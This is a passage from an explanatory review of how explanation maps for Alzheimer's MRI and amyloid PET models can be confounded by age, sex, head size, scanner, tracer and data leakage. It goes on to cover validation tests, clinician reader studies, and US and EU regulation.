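AUROC from age alone = Φ(age difference ÷ (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. In the MREF-AD data, patients averaged 76.6 years and healthy people 74.8, with a standard deviation of about 8 years. Age alone would give an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. If the patients had been eight years older, it would have been 0.76, and a map of the resulting model could still have highlighted the hippocampus and ventricles.

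Scans reveal age, but networks may estimate it only somewhat better than guessing the average age for everyone. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, trained networks to estimate age from ADNI scans and were off by 4.5 years on average. Guessing the average would have been off by about 5.8 years, since ages in their sample had a standard deviation of 7.3 years.

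Matching on age doesn't control for other diseases that shrink the hippocampus. A test for this would need people with a shrunken hippocampus but without Alzheimer's, such as people with memory problems and a negative amyloid scan. If a model that relies on the hippocampus labels most of them as Alzheimer's patients, its map highlights a region that really has shrunk but wrongly suggests that Alzheimer's is the cause.

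### Sex and head size

Networks can identify sex from a brain scan much more reliably than age. Avci and colleagues' network identified sex on ADNI with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. They then split each scan into one part that mostly kept anatomy and another that mostly kept contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. The anatomy part alone gave 0.93 and the contrast part alone 0.74. Software that evens out brightness between scanners therefore won't remove most of the information about sex.

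Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, showed that Alzheimer's models can exploit this information. They trained networks on ADNI scans in which diagnosis and sex were strongly correlated, then tested them on scans where the correlation was reversed. Performance fell, especially for Alzheimer's patients.

They also ranked brain regions by Grad-CAM scores and checked whether the regions that gained importance in the biased model were those that matter for recognising sex. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, but even unrelated rankings would give about 0.5, because both sides of the comparison subtract the ranking from the same unbiased model. In a permutation test that accounted for this, the result held for only one of the two sex-imbalanced data sets.

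A follow-up, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), trained a model on 174 healthy women, 4 healthy men, 2 women with Alzheimer's disease and 140 men with it, so sex almost always matched diagnosis. The biased model's ranking of 95 brain regions correlated at 0.89 with a sex classifier's ranking, after the researchers removed what both shared with a more balanced model. This shows that an Alzheimer's model can use sex as a shortcut, but not how often models trained on ordinary data do.

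A simple classifier predicted sex from the models' internal values with an AUROC of 0.79 for the most biased model and 0.76 for the balanced one. A model can therefore contain information about sex without relying on it for the diagnosis.

Much of the anatomical difference between the sexes comes from head size. In *Regional Brain Volume Variation Across Adulthood*, men's intracranial volume (the space inside the skull) was 10.4% larger than women's. Correcting for it reversed the sex difference in 14 of 19 regions, and the hippocampus was then larger in women. Correction can also change findings about disease risk. *APOE ε4-associated hippocampal atrophy trajectories across the Alzheimer's disease continuum* combined studies of carriers of the risk gene. In 14 groups with head-size correction, carriers' hippocampi were 0.41 standard deviations smaller. In 12 groups without it, the difference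 was 0.10 and not statistically significant. The groups contained different people and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the correction may not explain the whole gap.

MREF-AD, a model trained on both scans, is an example. Of its Alzheimer's patients, 57% were men (192 of 336), compared with 42% of the healthy people (268 of 637). Its MRI inputs were regional volumes in cubic millimetres. Zhuang and colleagues describe no correction for head size, and intracranial volume is not among the inputs they list. They standardized each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, but this does not correct for differences in head size between people.

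The sex imbalance has only a small effect on average volumes. With 15 percentage points more men, the patients' heads would be about 1.6% larger on average. This makes their hippocampi look slightly less shrunken, which hides a little of the disease signal. It adds to the signal in the ventricles, because larger heads tend to have larger ventricles and the disease also enlarges them. Part of the high weight on the MRI ventricles could therefore come from the sex ratio.

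The larger problem is variation between people. If hippocampal volume scaled exactly with head size, a healthy woman's hippocampus would be about 9% smaller than a healthy man's, which could look like early atrophy. A model can correct for this if it knows the person's sex. Suppose healthy hippocampi average 8.0 cm³ in men and 7.2 cm³ in women, and the disease removes 20%, leaving averages of 6.4 and 5.8 cm³. The best single cut-off for both sexes is about 6.8 cm³, while the best separate cut-offs are 7.2 cm³ for men and 6.5 cm³ for women. The single cut-off would misclassify a healthy woman with 6.6 cm³ as a patient, but the cut-off for women would classify her correctly.

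The demographic expert in MREF-AD could make this correction. The model adds up its experts' weighted outputs, so an expert that raises the Alzheimer's logit for men and lowers it for women has the same effect as separate cut-offs. Sex would then be a suppressor, which might help explain why this expert received one of the highest weights. But sex also predicts the label in these data. Classifying every man as a patient and every woman as healthy would give a balanced accuracy of 57.5% between patients and healthy people. In the general population, more women than men have Alzheimer's disease, so this cue is a shortcut created by recruitment.

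The published weights can't distinguish these two uses of sex, but two retraining experiments would help. If adding intracranial volume as an input lowered the demographic weight, the model had probably used sex as a stand-in for head size. If balancing the sexes across diagnoses lowered it, the model had probably used sex as a direct cue.

### Scanner and site

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) measured how easily a simple classifier can tell where a scan comes from, using MRI scans from six sites in an autism study. Scores ran from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. On scans shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, a classifier scored 0.95 for site, 0.33 for sex and almost 0 for age. A large network scored 0.95 for site after training on about 41,000 brain scans, and 0.96 with random weights. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the networks' internal values preserved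 at least 95% of the site score.

Alzheimer's studies usually strip the skull and align the scans to a standard brain. Rahbar did neither, so part of this signal may come from head position and the background. But the result shows that a network can preserve the site signal without training. Whether it then uses the signal for diagnosis depends on whether site predicts the diagnosis, as it does in the ADNI scans that Tinauer and colleagues listed.

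Sites differ in the participants they recruit as well as in their scanners. Rahbar cites a study by Yamashita and colleagues, who separated these effects by scanning the same people at several sites. Differences between scanners and differences between recruited groups were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

An importance score can't separate a scanner's technical effects from differences between the people scanned at each site. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), scanner identity scored higher than any other background variable in models trained on a large study of adolescents. The paper cautions that this score reflects both. The score may also be high partly because the model represents scanner identity with many input columns, whose scores the researchers combined.

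### Amyloid signal that changes without a change in plaques

On amyloid PET, a region's SUVR can rise or fall while its plaques stay the same. Four sources matter most.

**Tracer.** Different tracers can give different SUVRs for the same amount of plaque. Suppose a cortical SUVR of 1.2 counts as positive with one tracer and negative with another, and the second tracer is brighter in the brainstem. A model trained on both can use the brainstem to identify the tracer and apply the right cortical threshold. The brainstem would then be a suppressor, and a faithful map would highlight it even though it contains no useful disease signal. If patients received one tracer more often than controls did, the model could also use the brainstem as a shortcut for diagnosis.

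**Comparison region.** SUVR divides each region's signal by that of a comparison region, so an error in the comparison region changes every other region's value. For example, a cortical SUVR of 1.06 relative to the cerebellum is negative at the usual ADNI cut-off of 1.11, but if noise lowers the cerebellar reading by 5%, the SUVR becomes 1.06 ÷ 0.95 = 1.12, which is positive. A network that receives PET images without this division may need to use the cerebellum to do the scaling itself, so a faithful map could highlight the cerebellum in people who have no plaques there.

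Amyloid tracer uptake in white matter can vary with the condition of the nerve fibres, and damage from small-vessel disease can lower it. If researchers use white matter as the reference region, the lower uptake raises the SUVR of the whole cortex. If they use another region, it changes the signal that spills from white matter into the adjacent cortex.

**Signal spill-over in shrunken tissue.** A PET region mixes signal from grey matter, white matter and fluid. Suppose their true signals, relative to the comparison region, are 1.2, 1.8 and 0.2:

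| Share of the region | Grey matter | White matter | Fluid | Measured SUVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before atrophy | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.22 |
| Fluid replaces lost grey matter | 55% | 20% | 25% | 1.07 |
| White matter replaces lost grey matter | 55% | 35% | 10% | 1.31 |

The plaques in the remaining tissue are the same in all three rows, but only the second result would count as negative. The third case can occur when a region's border on the standard brain no longer fits the patient's thinner cortex. A model trained only on PET could therefore learn to detect atrophy, and its explanation map might highlight regions that shrink early but have few plaques.

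Researchers can correct for spill-over by using the MRI scan to estimate how much of each tissue a region contains. The correction raises the measured signal in thin cortex, but it also amplifies noise and any error in the tissue borders. Zhuang and colleagues do not name the tracer or comparison region for their SUVRs or describe any spill-over correction, so several of these explanations for the high PET weight on the brainstem remain possible.

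### Remedies and what they can remove by mistake

**Matching** means choosing groups of patients and healthy people with the same distribution of age, sex or another factor. It is simple and requires no assumption about how the factor affects the brain, but it discards data. Tinauer and colleagues kept 990 of 2,227 scans of healthy people. Matching on something the disease changes, such as total brain volume, also removes real atrophy from the comparison.

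Matching on age can also turn age from a confounder into a suppressor. After matching, age no longer predicts the diagnosis, but hippocampal volume still varies with age, so a model can judge a person's hippocampus better by accounting for their age. The map may therefore highlight signs of age, such as widened grooves in the cortex, even in a perfectly matched data set.

**Adjustment** uses a statistical formula to subtract the expected effect of a factor. *Distributional Characterization of ICV-Normalized Regional Brain Volumes in Alzheimer's Disease* corrects regional volumes for head size and estimates the difference between patients and healthy people with age in the formula, separately for each sex. The result depends on whose data researchers use to estimate the factor's effect. Suppose healthy people average 70 years old with a hippocampal volume of 100 units and lose 0.5 units a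 year, while patients average 78 years old and 80 units. If researchers estimate the effect of age from healthy people only, they expect 96 units at age 78, so they attribute 16 of the 20 units of difference to disease.

If researchers estimate the effect of ageing from patients and healthy people together without including the diagnosis, the patients' atrophy makes ageing look steeper. With equal groups, a standard deviation of 8 years within each group and the same 0.5-unit yearly loss among patients, the estimate is 0.9 units a year, and adjusting for age leaves a difference of only 12.8 units between the groups. *A machine learning approach for identifying anatomical biomarkers* avoids this error by using healthy people as the reference when it adjusts ADNI hippocampal volumes for age, sex and head size.

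Head size is relatively safe to adjust for because the inside of the skull doesn't shrink with the brain, but the method of adjustment still matters. Brzezinski-Rittner, Moqadam and colleagues (2026), in *Intracranial volume*, call head size a major confounder, especially in research on sex differences, and compare the four most common ways of adjusting for it.

**Harmonization** adjusts data from different scanners or sites to make them comparable. ComBat, a common method, shifts and rescales each measurement so that its average and spread agree across sites. *PANDA* (2026) points out that this assumes biological and scanner effects can be separated, which is not always true. Four of the ADNI sites that Tinauer and colleagues list supplied scans of patients only. If hippocampi at such a site are small, the site's data can't show whether the scanner or the disease is responsible, and ComBat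 could remove the disease signal. Including each person's diagnosis in the ComBat model protects the signal, but it can leak the diagnosis into the data if the test scans are harmonized the same way.

Harmonization also leaves many demographic cues in place, because they come mostly from anatomy. Avci and colleagues warn that removing anatomical variation indiscriminately could remove clinically useful information. Rahbar found that removing site signal from a network's internal values did no harm when the network predicted one label per person, but made it worse at outlining brain structures.

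A **confounder-only baseline** is a model trained on age, sex, site and scanner without the scan, whose performance is compared with the full model's. *Parcel2Progression* (2026) used one to check an Alzheimer's model that follows people over time, and found that age, sex, scanner manufacturer, magnetic field strength and site together predicted the diagnosis only weakly. The researchers also subtracted the linear effect of these factors from the model's internal values, and diagnostic performance remained stable. A network can still carry non-linear traces of a confounder after this subtraction, so the two checks are more convincing together than either alone.

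Zhuang and colleagues report no such baseline. A rough estimate from their published averages is that age, sex and years of education would together separate patients from healthy people with an AUROC of about 0.64, assuming the three are independent. Confounding is still possible when the baseline is weak, because the baseline covers only the factors that the researchers recorded, and a network may combine a confounder with disease signal. A strong baseline doesn't prove that a model is wrong either, since age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease and a model that deliberately includes it may be more useful to a clinician. The map is misleading when the model uses the hippocampus to estimate age and the paper presents the region as evidence of disease.

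## Validation needed before clinicians rely on the explanations

A clinician who acts on a model's regional importance scores assumes that the model's diagnosis is accurate, that the explanation is faithful to the model, and that seeing the explanation leads to a better decision. Researchers need to test accuracy on new patients whose condition they know by other means, and faithfulness through experiments on the model, such as removing a region from the input scan. Only a study of clinicians can show whether explanations improve decisions.

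The model's accuracy, the map's faithfulness to the model, and doctors' reading of the map each need separate evidence. A map can highlight the ventricles whatever the model uses, even if the model is accurate. A faithful map may also show the workings of a model that relies on differences between scanners instead of signs of disease. Even when the model is accurate and the map is faithful, a doctor can misread the map, for example by taking a high score for the hippocampus as proof of Alzheimer's disease in a patient with LATE.

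### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A wrong label now affects which drugs a patient gets. Chiumento, Killeen and colleagues, in *A Clinician-Informed Translational Roadmap*, note that doctors must confirm amyloid before they start lecanemab or donanemab, which clear it. A patient without amyloid gets no benefit from these drugs and still risks ARIA, which is swelling or small bleeds in the brain that show on MRI. In the main trial of lecanemab, 12.6% of people on the drug had swelling, compared with 1.7% on placebo. A patient whose amyloid is missed may progress past MCI or mild dementia, the stages both drugs are meant for, before anyone corrects the mistake.

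A model trained on clinical diagnoses can't establish eligibility, even if its map highlights the precuneus. A model trained to predict amyloid from MRI comes closer, but the one Chiumento and colleagues want to develop further, their earlier student network, reached an AUROC of at most 0.74. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have amyloid and the model's scores in the two groups follow bell curves of equal spread. At that AUROC, a cut-off that catches 45 of the 50 with amyloid also flags about 32 of the 50 without it. Using the model this way could spare about 23 people a PET scan, including five with amyloid, but a positive result couldn't justify treatment. Chiumento and colleagues propose using their network to decide whom to test further.

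Experts already agree closely on whether an amyloid PET scan is positive. In *Prognostic value of Amyloid PET in Real-World Amnestic MCI*, two specialists read 145 scans and reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.90 with assisted reading. A map showing why a model classified a scan as positive therefore has little room to improve that decision. It could help more with borderline scans, or with judging whether amyloid explains a patient's symptoms.

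### Eight tests, from the laboratory to the clinic

There are no agreed pass marks for explanations, so the table is a proposal. It puts the cheaper tests first so that a model that fails early is never used on patients.

| Test | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expected and spared regions, fixed before training | Expected regions outrank spared ones by more than control maps achieve | Spared regions or non-specific binding rank as high |
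| 2. Known signals | The explanation method finds the right region on the same type of scan | It highlights unrelated tissue |
| 3. Retraining | The same regions lead in nearly every retrained network | The ranking changes while accuracy stays the same |
| 4. Data split by patient | Accuracy holds when nobody is in both training and test data | Accuracy drops sharply |
| 5. External validation | Accuracy and maps hold at new sites, on new scanners and tracers, and in new populations | Either one deteriorates |
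| 6. Biomarkers or autopsy | Each person's map follows that person's own disease | Everyone gets the typical pattern |
| 7. Reader study | Clinicians decide better with the map than with the prediction alone, and no worse when the model is wrong | Clinicians accept more wrong predictions |
| 8. Prospective use | Fewer patients get a wrong diagnosis or treatment | Decisions don't change, or get worse |

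For amyloid PET in people with MCI, researchers might specify in advance that the precuneus, posterior cingulate and medial orbitofrontal cortex must rank above the precentral gyrus and primary visual cortex. They could also list the brainstem and white matter as regions where a high score triggers a check for tracer effects. Siegel and colleagues' experiments already provide the second test for MRI, but researchers would have to build one for amyloid PET.

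### Control maps and retraining

Researchers can estimate how closely an uninformative map would match the known disease pattern by generating control maps. In *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) trained CNNs on MRI scans of 854 dementia patients and 854 healthy people, matched on site, age and sex. They averaged the LRP maps of correctly classified patients and compared the result with a reference map of atrophy compiled from earlier studies. The correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.41 for maps from a network trained to recognise sex, 0.40 for a network with random weights and 0.12 for randomized images. The dementia map matched the reference best, but because the random-weight network reached 0.40, the 0.64 should be judged against a baseline well above zero.

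They also hid the highest-scoring regions in 20 steps and recorded how far the predicted probability of dementia fell. It fell by an average of 0.231 when the regions came from the dementia map, and by less than 0.01 with each control map. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the correlation. The controls also weaken the objection that a network reacts to any damaged image, because hiding the control maps' regions damaged the image too but hardly changed the output.

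Testing whether an explanation is stable across retrained networks takes more runs than papers usually report. If the hippocampus ranks among the top five regions in all five retrained networks, the true rate could still be as low as 48%. If it does so in 18 of 20, the plausible range is about 68% to 99%. Instability undermines the claim that the ranking reflects the disease, though each map may still be faithful to its own network.

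Chiumento and colleagues plan several of these checks for their own model, including hiding regions and testing whether regional rankings are stable. They intend to explain the model by training a second, simpler one to imitate it, using brightness and texture measurements from each region. SHAP would then score how much each region contributes to the simpler model's predictions. These scores can explain the original model only if the simpler one imitates it well, so they also plan to measure how closely the two models agree.

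### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training. In brain imaging, it usually happens because one person has several scans. Tinauer and colleagues used 990 patient scans from 159 people, about six each. If a researcher randomly assigned 80% of scans to training and 20% to testing, a test scan from someone with six scans would have more than a 99.9% chance of having another scan of the same person in the training data. A network could then get the diagnosis right by recognising the person. Tinauer and colleagues matched and counted people as well as scans, but not every study does.

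In 2020, Wen and colleagues reviewed studies that used CNNs to classify Alzheimer's disease and found that more than half may have had data leakage. In 2021, Yagis and colleagues found that putting MRI slices from the same person in both the training and test sets raised the accuracy of slice-based networks on ADNI by about 29%. When they assigned diagnoses at random, so that there was nothing to learn, accuracy was about 96% if they split the data by slice and 50% if they split it by person.

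Leakage also makes the explanations misleading. A network that recognises people relies on distinctive features of each brain, such as the folding of the cortex. A map that accurately showed these features would highlight parts of the temporal and parietal lobes, so it would partly match the pattern expected in Alzheimer's disease.

Leakage can also occur in less obvious ways, such as when researchers use the whole data set to choose regions, keep the best of many networks according to their test accuracy, or make rotated copies of scans before splitting the data. Researchers can prevent this by first dividing the people into training and test groups, then using only the training group for every step before testing, including harmonization and feature selection.

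### New sites, tracers and patients

External validation tests a finished model on people, sites and scanners not used to build it. For amyloid PET, the tracer matters as much as the scanner. *The impact of AI correction on Centiloid* covers 150 people who had scans with both florbetapir and NAV4694. Six physicians' visual readings agreed best with a cut-off of 15 Centiloids for NAV4694 and 29 for florbetapir, although the Centiloid scale is meant to make tracers comparable. A model validated only on florbetapir could therefore misjudge NAV4694 scans near the cut-off, and its regional scores could also change with the tracer.

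Memory clinics also see a different mix of patients. Most models learn to separate patients from healthy volunteers, whereas a clinic sees people with symptoms and has to find the cause. In *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe*, Persson, Rhodius‐Meester and colleagues (2025) tested commercial software that ranks hippocampal volume against healthy people of the same age and sex. In patients from an Oslo memory clinic, the ranking separated dementia from memory complaints without measurable impairment with an AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was 0.60 for separating people with confirmed amyloid and a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from people with other causes. A model that relies on the hippocampus could therefore match the reference pattern perfectly and still be of little use for identifying which disease a patient has.

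Positive results also become less reliable where the disease is rarer. If a model detects 90% of cases and correctly rules out the disease in 90% of people without it, a positive result is right 90% of the time when half the patients have the disease, but only 69% of the time when 20% do. An external test therefore needs a mix of patients like the one the clinic will see. It also needs enough of them, since estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 patients with the disease.

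The sixth test would check each patient's map against that patient's own biomarkers or autopsy, whereas Qiu and colleagues made their autopsy comparisons mostly at the group level.

### Reader studies in dementia

In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same kinds of scans with and without help, and researchers compare the results. The best-controlled dementia studies gave clinicians brain volume measurements as help, rather than maps of what a model used.

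In *Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia* (Pemberton, Goodkin and colleagues, 2021), nine raters assessed the MRI scans of 16 people with Alzheimer's disease, 14 with frontotemporal dementia (which first affects the frontal and temporal lobes) and 15 with memory concerns but normal test results. The raters were three consultant neuroradiologists, three trainees and three image analysts without clinical training. Each assessed every scan twice, once with a report comparing the person's regional brain volumes with those of healthy people. The report raised the share of patients recognised as abnormal from 71.5% to 82.2%. The share of controls recognised as normal fell from 78.5% to 72.3%, though this fall was not statistically significant. Across all readings, that is about 29 more correct detections and eight more false alarms. Accuracy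 rose significantly only among the consultants, from 71% to 80%. With the report, raters were also more confident when they wrongly called a scan abnormal.

Persson and colleagues found less benefit in a larger study. Two experienced neuroradiologists rated atrophy of the medial temporal lobe in 366 patients. Each rated about half the patients with the software's hippocampal ranking and the others without it, so neither saw a scan twice. The AUROC of their ratings for separating dementia from complaints without impairment was 0.76 without the ranking and 0.79 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The ranking alone reached 0.85. The neuroradiologists made little use of information that was better than their own ratings, so researchers designing a reader study can't assume that good information will change what doctors do.

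Only one of the dementia studies tested a map of a model's evidence on its own. In *Radiological classification of dementia from anatomical MRI assisted by machine learning-derived maps*, researchers trained support vector machines on 146 patients with early or late Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or depression, then printed posters of the weights, which show where tissue loss moves the classifier toward one diagnosis. Four radiologists classified the scans first without the posters and then with them. Accuracy improved by more than ten points for the two junior radiologists, but only for separating frontotemporal dementia from early-onset Alzheimer's disease, one of four comparisons. Part of the gain may come from seeing the scans a second time. The posters also showed the same map for every patient, so they are closer to a textbook illustration than to an explanation of one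 prediction.

Doctors using StateViewer, a Mayo Clinic system for FDG PET, had 3.3 times the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with doctors following standard practice, according to Halsey (2025), in *Mayo Clinic AI Tool Allows Rapid, Precise Identification of 9 Types*. The system compares a patient's scan with those of people whose diagnosis is known and uses coloured maps to show which areas match each of nine types of dementia. Mayo Clinic's announcement describes the result as "up to three times greater accuracy", but odds and accuracy are different quantities. If doctors were right 60% of the time without the tool, 3.3 times the odds would make them right 83% of the time, or 1.4 times as often. The published comparison is between standard practice and the whole tool, so it doesn't show how much the maps helped beyond the suggested diagnosis.

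Other researchers ask clinicians for their opinion of an explanation. Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, asked four radiologists and two neurologists to judge how useful their explanations for an MRI model would be. Such feedback can improve a design, but clinicians may like an explanation that doesn't help them.

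### When the model is wrong

Explanations could help doctors most by revealing wrong predictions. No dementia study has tested well whether they do this, so the nearest evidence comes from other diseases.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomized 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed short case histories and chest X-rays of people in acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for instance to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas the model had relied on.

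| Help given | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some of the biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, yet clinicians still followed the model. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a plausible range from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2, so the study rules out a large recovery but not a modest one. If the averages are accurate, AI help would stop improving accuracy overall once 20% of cases came from the biased model, or 33% with heatmaps, though that difference may be due to chance.

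The conditions also favoured the clinicians, because the heatmaps looked wrong. A biased Alzheimer's model that estimated age from the hippocampus would produce a map that looked right, and a doctor would have even less reason to doubt it. A map can also fail to reveal a missed case. Leonardsen and colleagues, like many researchers, set up LRP to favour evidence for dementia. If the network overlooks a patient's disease, such a map shows little, much as it would for a healthy person.

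Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which 861 clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had ten clinicians, and only eight studies had a low risk of bias. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Decisions improved in 23 of 34, but that count includes studies where the improvement came from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. In one, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRI scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI prediction and 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps were added. The maps added at most 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes neurosurgeons made to their answers because of the maps were wrong.

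Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the model got wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted 86% of deliberately wrong predictions. Both designs that helped made clinicians weigh alternatives. One presented the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. These two studies had 10 and 16 participants, so the approach is promising but unproven.

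A breast imaging study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, tested the heatmap separately from the rest of the AI's output. Radiologists were right 75.0% of the time working alone, 75.3% with the heatmap, and 77.8% when they also saw the prediction and the network's certainty. When they changed their answer because of the heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% for the other changes.

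### A reader study for Alzheimer's scans

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, a study of diabetic eye disease, provides a good basic design. Six ophthalmologists graded images without AI help, then with the AI's prediction and confidence, and then with an explanation as well. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation. A study of Alzheimer's disease should randomize the order of the conditions and use different scans in each, so that improvement from seeing a scan again isn't mistaken for a benefit of the AI's help.

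The validation cases need to include wrong predictions with convincing maps. Suitable patients include people over 80 with small hippocampi and negative amyloid scans, whom the model labels as having Alzheimer's disease while highlighting the medial temporal lobe. Patients with posterior cortical atrophy would test the opposite error, in which clinicians reject a correct prediction because its map is unfamiliar. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so it couldn't show whether the explanations would also have persuaded people to accept bad advice.

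In a fourth condition, clinicians would see the same typical Alzheimer's map for every patient the model classifies as ill. If this map raises accuracy and confidence as much as the patient's own map does, the personal map adds nothing. The study would also need more readers than usual. Pemberton and colleagues estimated from their results that a study like theirs needs 30 readers for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit and 45 for a 95% chance. Detecting the smaller effect of adding a map to a prediction would take more readers.

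### Use with real patients

Clinicians may ignore explanations in practice even if those explanations helped them in an experiment. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, four tested explanations in or near routine care. In one, 45 emergency department physicians received an accurate AI prediction and a Grad-CAM heatmap for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, and their diagnoses didn't change. Another reported better diagnosis at three centres. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients fared better, and none followed clinicians long enough to show whether they learn when to distrust a model or become worse at reading scans without it.

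A prospective study in a memory clinic could count outcomes that matter to patients: how many had an unnecessary PET scan, how many with amyloid missed treatment, and how many received a diagnosis that biomarkers later overturned. The study would also have to continue after the clinic starts using the model, because equipment changes. The scanner used by Persson and colleagues had two major hardware upgrades between 2010 and 2020, either of which could have changed a model's scores.

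### Whether to require explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't justify individual decisions to a doctor or patient. A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If it highlights part of a lung, the viewer can't tell whether the model responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a property of the image, and tends to assume the model used the feature a doctor would have looked for. A highlighted hippocampus is ambiguous in the same way. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous testing on separate populations instead, and point out that doctors prescribe some drugs based on trials without fully knowing how they work.

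The opposing case rests on trust, accountability and catching errors. Dang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Multimodal neuroimaging and AI integration in cognitive disorders* that opaque models undermine clinicians' trust, and that doctors need to understand a prediction to plan treatment. Trust is the weakest argument, because an explanation that makes doctors trust a wrong prediction does harm, and heatmaps raise trust far more reliably than they improve accuracy.

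Accountability is a better reason to require explanations. A doctor who starts a patient on lecanemab must be able to justify the choice. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* (2026) argues that explanations should meet the standard expected of human reasoning. It cites a review that found that the need for explanations depends on the risk, so an opaque but accurate model can be acceptable for low-risk screening but not for high-risk treatment. But if a method often highlights the wrong tissue, its heatmaps may give the doctor a false justification. Amyloid level and hippocampal volume are sounder reasons because another doctor can check them on the scans.

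The argument about errors is the strongest, at least for developers. A performance test can't expose a shortcut that works in every data set it uses. If all the hospitals in a test prepared their scans with the same skull-stripping program, a model that relied on that program's quirks would pass external validation and then fail at hospitals that used a different one. A faithful map could reveal the problem before that happened. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find faults. Developers have time, control maps and thousands of cases, whereas the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had one heatmap at a time and didn't benefit measurably from it.

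An explanation might show a doctor that a model's average accuracy doesn't apply to a particular patient, for example because the model relied on an old stroke. Critics of the performance-first view can make this argument, and it is plausible, but no reader study in dementia has shown that explanations help in this way. On present evidence, there is a good case for requiring developers to investigate what their models use, and for requiring any company that shows explanation maps to doctors to prove that the maps are faithful to the model. The case for requiring every diagnostic tool to display a map is poor.

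### Regulators and reporting guidelines

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heatmap to an Alzheimer's model doesn't free it from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the statute itself excludes image analysis. For AI devices that need review, the FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 asks manufacturers to describe the model and its data, report performance in relevant subgroups and explain the device's limits to users. Clearance doesn't establish that a tool improves decisions, and Pemberton and colleagues note that most commercial reports of brain volume had gone no further than regulatory approval in the United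 States or Europe.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. Developers must make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act doesn't prescribe heatmaps or any other explanation method. Singh and colleagues write that EU law requires AI systems to explain their decisions under a "right to explanation", but the Act's version of that right applies to a separate list of uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, which does not include diagnostic software. The rules for medical devices were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

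Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, has 27 items for studies that develop or test prediction models, including the source of the data, how the researchers divided them, and performance across groups of people. STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and includes the reference test that supplied the true diagnosis. Following either guideline would make leakage and narrow patient samples easier to spot. TRIPOD+AI has no item for tests of faithfulness, so a paper can follow it completely and still present a ranking of brain regions that nobody has checked against the model.
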